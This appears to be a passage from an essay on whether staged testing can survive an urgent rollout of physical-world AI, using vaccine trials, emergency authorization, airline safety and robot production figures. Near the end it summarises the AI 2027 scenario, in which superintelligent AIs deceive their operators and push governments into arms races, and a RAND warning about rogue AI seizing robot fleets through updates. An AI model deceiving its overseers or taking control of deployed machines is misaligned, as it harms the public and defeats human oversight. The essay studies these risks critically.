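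Early release then reduced the evidence the trials could collect later. Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that the trials should keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible, to show how long protection lasted and whether slower harms appeared. But once a vaccine was known to work, it was hard to ask volunteers to go without it, and within months Pfizer and Moderna offered their placebo groups the vaccine. A long trial that overlaps with public use will often lose its control group this way. The same could happen to a robot trial if the households without robots were free to buy them.

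### The fight over two months

The programme almost lost its most important gate because of the 2020 election. That summer the FDA told companies what it would want before granting an emergency use authorization (EUA), which allows the use of an unapproved product in a declared emergency. One requirement was a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had been observed for that long.

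Krause and Gruber explained that the FDA chose two months because harms that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, which leaves some time for doctors to notice and assess them. The wait also allows a better test of the benefit, since early antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination and a shorter trial might measure protection only at its height. The FDA generally wants six months of safety data for full approval, and Krause and Gruber accepted that the new technologies gave some reason to wait longer than two. They thought that long experience with vaccines, together with the emergency, justified the shorter wait. Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, reported that Marks also said the trials were big enough to have at least 3,000 people past the two-month mark.

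President Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready before the election on 3 November, and the two-month rule made that almost impossible. White House officials held back the FDA's written guidance for more than three weeks, according to a congressional investigation covered in PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*. On 23 September Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, that the White House would not approve the guidance. WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House* reported that an official argued there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement.

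The FDA published the two-month standard anyway on 6 October, in an appendix to a briefing document for its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance the same day, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

The guidance was not binding, but the companies publicly supported a strict standard, even though one close to a result might have been expected to welcome a weaker rule. In September nine of them had jointly pledged to apply only after a phase 3 trial showed their vaccine was safe and effective. Their trade association asked the government to publish the guidance. Pfizer's chief executive denied ever discussing it with the White House, according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*. Pfizer had expected trial results by late October, but it did not apply until it had the two months of follow-up.

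Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who sat on Pfizer's board, said that developers would follow the guidance because they cared most about public confirmation of the FDA's role. They were about to offer a new product to healthy people who could refuse it, and polls showed that most Americans expected Trump to force the FDA's decision. The agency's record had not helped, since it had authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 that spring and revoked the authorization in June. But the need for public trust cannot fully explain the companies' conduct, because the FDA had told them what it expected and could turn down any that ignored it. Their conduct therefore does not show how they would have behaved without a regulator that could refuse them.

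The gate survived only because FDA officials were willing to bypass the White House and had a public committee to send their document to. The pressure returned in December, when Meadows telephoned Hahn the day after the committee met to discuss Pfizer's vaccine and demanded authorization as fast as possible. The FDA had already decided to grant it.

### What only mass use revealed

Three serious side effects became clear only after the public began to receive the vaccines.

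| Side effect | Vaccine | Early estimate of the rate | Time from first public doses to official warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Pfizer | 11.1 per million doses | One day, in Britain |
| Anaphylaxis | Moderna | 2.5 per million doses | Known from Pfizer's vaccine before release |
| Blood clots with low platelets | Janssen | About 2 per million doses | Six weeks |
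| Myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle | Pfizer and Moderna | About 41 per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 | Six months |

GAO took the anaphylaxis rates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). More than 70% of the cases began within 15 minutes, which made the connection to the vaccine hard to miss. The Janssen clots were harder to recognise. The CDC and the FDA recommended a pause on 13 April 2021, when they knew of six cases among nearly seven million doses. They had found fifteen cases by the time they lifted the pause ten days later, with a warning. Myocarditis took longest to recognise, partly because it mainly affects young men, who were among the last to become eligible, and partly because they sometimes get it without a vaccine.

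The phase 3 trials were too small to establish any of these risks. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so by the 3/n rule, a harm that none of them suffered could still have had a true rate of about 140 per million. At the anaphylaxis rate the CDC later measured, a trial of that size would have had half a case on average. Pfizer's would have had fewer because it excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

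Johnson & Johnson's trial did produce a warning. It stopped in October, as it should have, when a young man fell ill, probably with the same clotting disorder that led to the pause in April. But investigators did not yet know of the disorder, and a single case could not show whether the vaccine was to blame. Further cases during public use of the vaccine settled the question.

All three harms usually begin within days or weeks of a dose, so following the volunteers for six months instead of two would have added little. A trial of several million people would have found all three. On this evidence, the shortened follow-up harmed the public less than the critics feared. That was partly luck, because if a harm had taken a year to appear, tens of millions of people would have been vaccinated before anyone saw it.

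The programme also depended on monitoring after authorization. Marks had said that large surveillance databases would make up for the shorter follow-up, and noted that the country had nothing like them during its 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. Public use became another stage, in which people were assigned to watch the results and could stop the rollout. Without that monitoring, the first six clots might have looked like unrelated strokes.

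### Could a robot maker do the same?

Commentators already make the comparison with AI, for instance in the Washington Examiner opinion article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). A maker of household robots could certainly overlap its stages in the same way. Suppose it normally runs ten robots for 100 days, reviews the results for six months, runs a thousand robots for another 100 days, and then spends seven months setting up a factory. The whole process takes about 590 days. If the company instead starts the review after 30 days of the pilot, finishes it in three weeks, and builds the factory during the trials, it needs about 150 days. It still collects all 1,000 robot-days from the pilot and all 100,000 from the larger trial.

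Overlapping the stages loosens the cap on the damage. When the larger trial starts, the maker has only 300 clean robot-days instead of 1,000. Under the 3/n rule, the larger trial could then have up to 1,000 serious accidents, compared with 300 after a full pilot. The maker would stop long before that, provided it was monitoring the robots and could recall them.

The Institute for Progress's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* argues that some features of the programme were specific to COVID-19 and others can be reused. Physical-world AI only partly shares the features that let the vaccine stages overlap safely.

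Operation Warp Speed started with science that was largely finished. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn't and Can't Do* (2022) stresses that the key ideas behind mRNA vaccines came from decades of earlier work. D'Souza and colleagues add that crash programmes can apply new science but rarely create it. In the 1940s the US military got a flu vaccine in under two years because researchers had been doing the preparatory research since the 1930s, while similar efforts against anthrax failed. A platform does not need a long public record, since nobody had licensed an mRNA vaccine before 2020, but its earlier products have to be a good guide to the next one.

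That holds for a robot's motors and batteries, and for the pipes and valves of a chemical plant, but it is doubtful for the AI that controls them. A new model may handle situations differently from its predecessor in ways that nobody can predict from the old test results, and in a fast takeoff the differences between generations would grow. A robot maker could reasonably reuse old data on how hard an arm can hit someone, but would have much less reason to reuse data on when the robot decides to move the arm.

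A vaccine also stays the same between the trial and the clinic, whereas robot software changes every few weeks. Overlapping the stages makes these changes harder to manage. If the pilot exposes a fault after the larger trial has begun, the maker must either leave the fault in a thousand homes or change the product mid-trial. In a fast takeoff, competitors would be offering customers much newer systems before even the 150-day schedule had ended. A maker could freeze its software until the trial was over, as long as it could survive falling behind. Plant operators could accept a freeze more easily, because a factory that runs well has less reason to replace its controller every month.

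The FDA had enough staff to review the data in three weeks and the power to refuse authorization. Nuclear plants have regulators with comparable power, but in the United States nobody has to approve an ordinary household robot before it goes on sale. Where reviewers exist, faster review requires more of them. War on the Rocks argues that a 30-day deadline for deploying AI models undercuts the purpose of military evaluation. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. By contrast, the FDA in 2020 sped up its review for a handful of products that it had been following for months.

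Vaccine makers also had a strong reason to want a trusted independent reviewer, because the people at risk could refuse the vaccine. A company that sells robots to families has a similar incentive, and it too could suffer from a rival's scandal. The incentive is weaker when a warehouse owner buys robots that other people must work beside, and weaker still when the buyer is an army at war. A state could restore some of the incentive by copying the 2020 vaccine contracts and promising to buy from several robot makers, but only after their products passed an independent trial. Makers would then lose less by finishing second and gain nothing by skipping the trial.

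Vaccines and physical-world AI differ most in how harm spreads. None of the six vaccines could pass from one person to another, and each recipient's reaction was a separate event. The clots appeared one patient at a time, which is why regulators could stop after six cases. A household robot that drops things or trips people would also cause scattered accidents, and its maker would have better records of them than any vaccine regulator has of side effects, since the robot can log everything it does. But a bad update or a hack could affect every robot in the fleet within minutes, and an AI-run plant's first accident could injure thousands of neighbours who never agreed to a trial. In such cases, close monitoring after release is a poor substitute for earlier testing, because the first sign of trouble may be the disaster itself.

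## The view that in an emergency delay is the greater danger

Operation Warp Speed saved most of its time without giving up evidence. Some people go further and argue that in an emergency, the evidence from a stage may not be worth waiting for.

Suppose an epidemic is killing 1,000 people a day, and a network of AI-run laboratories could make a drug that stops it. The operators want to run one laboratory for 60 days before they start the rest. On this view the pilot is dangerous, because up to 60,000 people will die while it runs. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients an earlier start would have saved, whereas people know whom to blame if a laboratory accident kills someone. The same reasoning applies to future harm, for instance when a careless rival is about to deploy a dangerous system. The Pentagon has similarly argued that slowness is the greater risk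 in military AI.

### A lower standard, by law

American drug law already reflects a version of this view. The COVID-19 vaccines received emergency use authorizations under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. Under this statute, the FDA can authorize an unapproved drug, vaccine or medical device only after the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it. The emergency generally has to involve a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. The secretary can make the declaration before any harm occurs, because a significant potential for an emergency is enough.

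The FDA must then conclude that the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease and that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective" against it. The product's known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) contrasts this test with the strict standard of safety and efficacy for ordinary approval. Emergency authorization can rest on much weaker evidence, because the statute calls for data from well-controlled trials only "if available". Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) count more than 400 emergency use authorizations in roughly the first 13 months of the pandemic, for products from ventilators to vaccines, based on varying kinds of evidence. The statute sets no minimum follow-up period,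 so the FDA itself chose the two months it wanted from vaccine makers.

An EUA is provisional and lapses when the declaration ends. The FDA must review it periodically and can revoke it if the product no longer meets the test, as it did with hydroxychloroquine. As far as circumstances allow, the FDA must also require monitoring for side effects and make sure recipients know they can refuse. If an unapproved product is still in emergency use after a year, the government must tell its maker in writing what is preventing its approval.

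The statute allows stages to overlap or be skipped. The FDA may, but need not, require a company to keep collecting data on safety and effectiveness, and the law does not treat emergency use as a clinical trial. How much evidence companies still collect therefore depends largely on the conditions the FDA sets.

Revoking an emergency use authorization (EUA) protects people only from future use. An EUA also needs an ordinary standard to depart from, which exists for AI in medical devices but not for ordinary household robots.

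### The break-even risk

The EUA test weighs benefits against risks without putting numbers on either. A simple numerical rule is to skip a stage if early use would save more lives than the added chance of disaster multiplied by the disaster's death toll.

In the epidemic example, skipping the pilot saves at most 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 lives. If the worst accident, the release of an engineered pathogen, would kill 10 million people, the break-even added risk is 60,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. Under the rule, skipping the pilot is better if it raises the probability of the accident by less than that.

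The figure of 60,000 holds only if the drug works and reaches everyone at once. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, pointed out that the value of a faster vaccine trial depends on whether people can expect to get the vaccine, and the value of using a drug early depends on access in the same way. If the drug reaches half of the patients who would otherwise die, and saves half of those, early use saves 15,000 lives and the break-even risk falls to 0.15 points. If the drug also has only an even chance of working at all, which might still count as "may be effective", the break-even risk falls to 0.075 points, an eighth of the original.

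The answer depends even more on whether the accident can be stopped. If the operators could detect it and stop it after 1% of the harm, it would kill 100,000 people, and the break-even risk would rise to 60 percentage points. So the rule will often favour early use of a robot fleet in a deadly emergency, if the fleet's faults show quickly and its maker can switch it off. But if the accident could kill all eight billion people on Earth, the break-even risk would be less than one in 100,000.

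Defenders of speed can fairly reply that the deaths of patients while a pilot runs are as permanent as deaths from an accident. But the losses from waiting build up day by day, and the operators can end the wait whenever they like, whereas they cannot recall a pathogen once it is released.

The added risk is the hardest number to estimate. It is the product of the chance that the laboratories have a dangerous hidden fault, the chance that the pilot would expose it in time for a repair, and the chance that an unrepaired fault would cause the accident. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault and a 10% chance that an unrepaired fault would cause the accident. If the pilot were certain to expose the fault in time, skipping it would add 1 percentage point of risk, so the operators should keep it. If the pilot would do so only half the time, skipping it would add 0.5 points, and under the rule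 they should cut it. However dangerous the system is, a small pilot that would probably miss the fault is hard to defend while people are dying.

But the operators do not know how likely a hidden fault is, and the pilot was partly meant to find out. Even a perfect pilot is not worth 60,000 lives if the chance is 1%, but at 30%, a pilot that would catch the fault only a quarter of the time is worth keeping. By the 3/n rule, operators would need about 500 accident-free independent trials to rule out an accident risk above 0.6%, and nobody can deploy the whole network 500 times. Experience is also a poor guide, because operators who add a full percentage point of risk by skipping the pilot, well above break-even, will usually avoid a disaster and may conclude that they never needed the pilot.

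Another option is to shorten the pilot. A five-day delay would cause at most 5,000 deaths, so the pilot would need to reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points to be worth running. Frequent faults tend to show up early, so even a short pilot could catch them.

### Infecting volunteers to save months

In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (March 2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the long phase 3 trials of COVID-19 vaccines with challenge trials. These need far fewer people and far less time because researchers infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for chance infections. Eyal and colleagues suggested about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45. They thought this could bring a vaccine forward by several months, and warned that every week of delay would mean many thousands of deaths worldwide.

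They still wanted safety testing. They would have kept the early trials and, if the challenge trial succeeded, followed at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including the elderly, for short-term side effects. The safety trial would have been smaller than a normal phase 3, and there would have been less direct evidence that the vaccine protected older people.

The most obvious objection was that doctors would be exposing healthy people to a virus that might kill them. Eyal and colleagues answered that adults can consent to such risks, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. Some scientists thought even one volunteer's death would be unconscionable. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) replied that it could be equally unconscionable to let tens of thousands die by refusing volunteers who understood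 the risk.

That risk turned out to be small. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) reports that by the time British researchers submitted their plans, the estimated chance of death for a young, healthy volunteer was 1 in 250,000. In a trial of 250 people, that is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone dies. Doctors knew much less about the chance of lasting illness.

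The practical objection proved stronger, because challenge trials take time to set up. Researchers first have to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. Berry and colleagues simulated several trial designs for a vaccine that was 50% effective, including a challenge trial and an adaptive trial. An adaptive trial is a large ordinary trial that researchers can stop at a monthly check once the results are clear. In one of their main scenarios, a challenge trial that took 30 days to set up delivered a vaccine a month sooner than the adaptive trial and prevented about 8,000 more American deaths. If the set-up took 90 days, the vaccine arrived a month later than with the adaptive trial, and about 8,000 more people died.

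In the same scenario, the adaptive trial prevented about 23,000 more deaths than a traditional trial that followed every volunteer for six months. Improving the ordinary trial's design thus saved nearly three times as many lives as the challenge trial could add, without deliberately infecting anyone. Anyone who proposes to cut a stage should compare the cut with the fastest sound version of that stage, because comparing it with a slow version exaggerates how many lives the cut would save.

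Challenge trials started too late to speed up the first COVID-19 vaccines, as advocates had hoped they would. Pfizer and Moderna had their phase 3 results in November 2020, and the British researchers didn't infect their first volunteers until March 2021. Rosenheck accepts that challenge trials might have helped if the first vaccines had failed, and Berry and colleagues thought it worth preparing one as insurance.

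### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the harm done by delaying AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

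This figure compares launching now with never launching, so it has no bearing on whether to spend two months on a pilot. The break-even rule applies to that decision. At 170,000 deaths a day, a 60-day stage loses at most 10.2 million lives, about an eighth of one percent of the world's population. If the stage lowers the chance that everyone is killed by more than an eighth of a percentage point, it saves more lives than it loses, even counting only people alive today.

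When Bostrom allows for waiting, the tolerable risk also falls sharply. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate in the model, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or today if that comes out negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, r is 0.223 and the best launch date is 3.2 years away, when the risk has dropped to about 10%. After that, ordinary deaths cost more than further safety work gains. With a starting risk of 5%, the same formula gives an immediate launch.

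Bostrom's paper gives good reasons to keep a short final stage before full deployment, despite its reputation as a case for haste. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. If so, the best plan often includes a pause of months or a few years at that point, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Adding safety tests improves the expected outcome further, because the developer can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it fails. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

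In the blog post *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes the main objections, which are that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations and ignores much of what living people care about, and that Bostrom never mentions their consent. Extinction would prevent every future life, and Bostrom's own 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if one counts those lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the paper deliberately takes only the perspective of existing people. Bostrom would not endorse that perspective by itself, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible overall view.

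This reply does not deal with consent. Haggstrom would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Challenge-trial volunteers choose their risk, and people offered a product under an emergency use authorization can refuse it, but the neighbours of an AI-run laboratory have no such choice. The decision may also fall to people who are unusually willing to take risks. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more.

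### Deploying before a careless rival does

Holden Karnofsky, who later led work on Anthropic's safety policy, considers a different emergency in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*. A careful hypothetical company, "Magma", expects to build AI that could transform the world within a year, and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. Karnofsky calls the danger that others will deploy powerful, unsafe systems "inaction risk". He argues that once Magma is confident its own AI is safe, it should urgently deploy that AI as a defence, for example to find and patch security holes or help governments detect dangerous projects.

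If Magma's system and its rival's could cause the same disaster, the death toll is the same on both sides of the break-even rule and cancels out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival deploys during a 60-day stage, a 20% chance that its system then causes the disaster, and a 50% chance that Magma's early deployment would prevent the disaster. Cutting the stage removes 1 percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the added risk from faults in Magma's own system is less than 1 point.

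The result depends heavily on whether early deployment would stop the rival's disaster. AI that protects a power grid from attack or detects new pathogens might do so. Most physical-world AI, such as a safe warehouse robot, would do nothing to stop a competitor's dangerous system. Companies that wait to deploy it may still lose customers, but the defence argument does not cover that competitive pressure.

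Every developer that considers itself the careful one can also make this argument. If two companies each see the other as the careless rival, both will cut stages from their rollouts, and each will take the other's haste as proof that it was right. Karnofsky partly anticipates this, saying that deploying a system that might well be catastrophic, because others are about to deploy something worse, should be a "true last resort". He wants a high bar for that decision because developers may be biased toward thinking the world is better off if they act first.

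Karnofsky has also suggested that companies write the exception into their voluntary safety commitments in advance, as an "escape clause" that would release a company if a rival that did not follow such rules came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for revising its safety policy in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Critics responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the revision, objected that a company has not committed to a pause if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that such commitments were always supposed to work by leading to government policy. Without that policy, the developer decides for itself whether its rival is careless enough and close enough to justify an exception, whereas a drug company cannot grant itself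 an EUA.

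## The view that the physical world sets its own pace

Some researchers think practical limits will slow the rollout of physical-world AI whatever anyone intends. Even a developer that gives in to pressure from a rival or an emergency can't put a million robots into homes until factories have made them. Factories take time to build, buyers want to try a machine before they order thousands, and accidents lead to lawsuits and bans. If these researchers are right, there will be time for trials even in a race.

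Most robots in workplaces today are conventional machines. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Humanoid robots, which might one day do most manual work, are still rare. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, puts production in 2025 at about 16,000. Toyota alone may need 400,000 robots from 2028, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Most of these would be conventional equipment, and the company has not approved a budget.

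Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000 worldwide, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. An industry report covered in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Counterpoint's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Global humanoid robot shipments top 16,000 in the third quarter* (2026). Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other places where robots serve the public. Factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do the work.

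### From the laboratory to the factory floor

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI deployment in general will be slow. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and getting people to adopt them. They expect product development and adoption to take decades, even if invention becomes arbitrarily fast. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

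Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because testing rarely covers every condition of use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Developers could make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last without putting people in danger, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

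These examples also weaken the argument, because they show that while some limits on deployment are physical, others last only as long as people choose to keep them. Self-driving cars spread slowly partly because developers and regulators kept the stages small, so their history cannot show that the stages would survive if people stopped insisting on them. And hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its poor performance was discovered.

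Factories and parts both limit how quickly robot production can grow. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a manufacturer can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The humanoid in their calculations also needs six planetary reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they all went to humanoids.

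Suppliers could expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drone production faces weaker limits. During the war in Ukraine, producers of small piloted drones started in workshops and reached more than 2 million a year.

Robots also need setting up at each site. *Agility Digits humanoid robots fetch and carry bins* describes how Agility's engineers map a workplace before the company's humanoids arrive, then configure each task, including where the robot picks up a bin and where it puts it down. The article cites an estimate that only about 200 humanoids were working in factories.

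Customers run their own trials because a stopped production line is expensive. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, a factory that runs at 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and a stopped line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Even at $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million. Many industrial customers therefore want 99.99% reliability, which would cut the loss to about three minutes a month. Agility has reached that level in some specific applications, but not in general-purpose work.

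However, a customer's trial mainly protects the customer's output. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone once in every 1,000 days of round-the-clock work, and each injury stops the line for an hour. The robot would be out of action for one hour in 24,000, well within the 99.99% standard.

A maker that is liable for the injuries its robots cause will owe more compensation as its fleet grows, so it has a reason to expand slowly while the accident rate is uncertain. Public opposition can stop a rollout altogether, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies would let AI developers scale up experiments on people quickly. But liability and public opposition respond mostly to harm that people have already seen and traced to the machine. They do less to slow a company that has run a short pilot without injuries and believes its product is safe.

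### What a crash costs the maker

Competition might even reward caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the robotaxi company Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. They acknowledge that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and early aviation, cut safety to compete. In their account, companies did this because other people bore the cost of poor safety, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear it.

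Airline deregulation provides a natural test of whether competition erodes safety. In 1978 Congress ended federal control over American airlines' fares and routes, and critics feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance to compete on price. Accident rates kept falling. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

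Fear of losing customers is probably not the main reason airlines stayed safe after deregulation. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a serious accident cost an airline's shareholders only about 1% of the company's value on average, and found little effect on demand. An earlier study by Rose linked lower profits to higher accident rates, particularly at smaller airlines, so financial pressure did seem to matter. Deregulation also left the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rules in force. The airline record is therefore good evidence that competition and safety can coexist under a strong regulator, but weak evidence that the market would protect safety without one.

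Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a manufacturer may compromise on safety even when a crash would be ruinous. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its new MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee found in its final report in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's 737 MAX programme under great financial pressure, which led to efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, so it had a reason to play down what was new. An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA found signs of undue pressure on Boeing engineers who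 did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. Afterwards, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software, and regulators grounded it only after the second crash. This is comparable to a staged rollout in which a fault appears but deployment continues.

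The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, but the company kept most of its customers. Airbus, the only other large supplier, had years of orders to fill. A manufacturer loses its market after a crash only if buyers can go elsewhere. Even then, the loss comes later, if at all, whereas a missed deadline costs money immediately. A robot maker in a fast takeoff would face the same trade-off with much shorter deadlines.

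### Robots that build robots

The opposing case is that AI would remove the physical constraints too. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, which could then build factories and more robots. Today, building factories much faster than the workforce grows makes little sense because nobody would be available to staff them. An economy that could manufacture workers could reinvest far more of what it produced.

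Binder estimated the speed from 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables imply that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even with no new technology. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

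Forethought, the research group that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, interviewed Binder in *How fast is post-AGI growth?*. The interview presents an economy that doubles roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. Binder thinks restraint would be unstable because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

Individual buyers would be in a hurry too. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. On those figures, a customer who waits 100 days for a pilot to finish gives up $72,000 in savings per robot, more than twice its price. Few factory owners would wait that long unless a rule required it or they seriously feared accidents.

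However, these doubling times are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Binder calls a few years' delay in adoption a "rounding error" because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But an intermediate-speed takeoff lasts only months to a few years, so the delay could last as long as the takeoff. Binder makes a good case that physical limits would not hold robots back for long, but largely concedes that they would during the takeoff itself.

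Events move faster in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AIs in the United States and China each convince their country's military in 2028 that the other side is building terrifying new weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

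That is 12 million a year, two years before the date by which Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible. The figures differ largely because Denain and Rivière assume that human managers run the expansion and mostly set aside robots that build robots, while *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent managers and counts robots of every type.

The zones are a bigger threat to staged rollout than the production figures. A government needs time to build a gear factory, but it can suspend inspections and permits in a chosen area as soon as it decides to. Inside such a zone, the state might be regulator and main customer at once, so nobody would have both the power and the motive to insist on a trial. *AI 2027* is a scenario, so it cannot show that governments would do this, and its AI systems are deceiving their operators. But two governments that feared each other could decide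 to do so without a deceptive AI's advice. New medicines in the scenario still have to go through the FDA, faster than before but "excruciatingly" slowly. *AI 2027* apparently assumes that governments would drop rules for arms factories well before they dropped them for drugs.

### A fleet already in place

Limits on production slow the rollout of a new AI system only if it needs new machines. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. The paper is concerned with hackers, hostile states and rogue AI, but a well-meaning maker could also use an update to install a barely tested AI on every robot it had ever sold. The new system would then go from trial to mass use overnight, even if gears or factories were in short supply.

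The pilot with ten household robots took a hundred days to collect 1,000 robot-days of experience. A million robots running new software collect that much in under a minute and a half. If the new software caused serious accidents at the highest rate consistent with a pilot that had none, about three would happen in that time.

A large fleet also makes careful testing faster. If the maker sends the update to 1% of the robots first, those 10,000 robots collect 1,000 robot-days in less than two and a half hours. For faults that show up immediately, this canary stage would delay the full release by less than a day, so competition would be a weak reason to skip it.

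Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should accept updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. That would make hijacking harder, but it would not stage the rollout, because most robots in a fleet that charges daily would have the new software within a day. Their proposal to give a robot only the computing power its job requires would do more to slow deployment. If the robot could not run a larger model itself or connect to one remotely, its maker would have to change the hardware before upgrading the model, and physical limits would slow the rollout again.

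Few of today's 5 million industrial robots could change this much through software. Most repeat motions that an engineer programmed, and many would need cameras and new controllers before an AI could use them for anything else. The risk is greater for the humanoids, drones and self-driving vehicles now on sale, because their makers design them to improve through updates.

### Which brakes would hold

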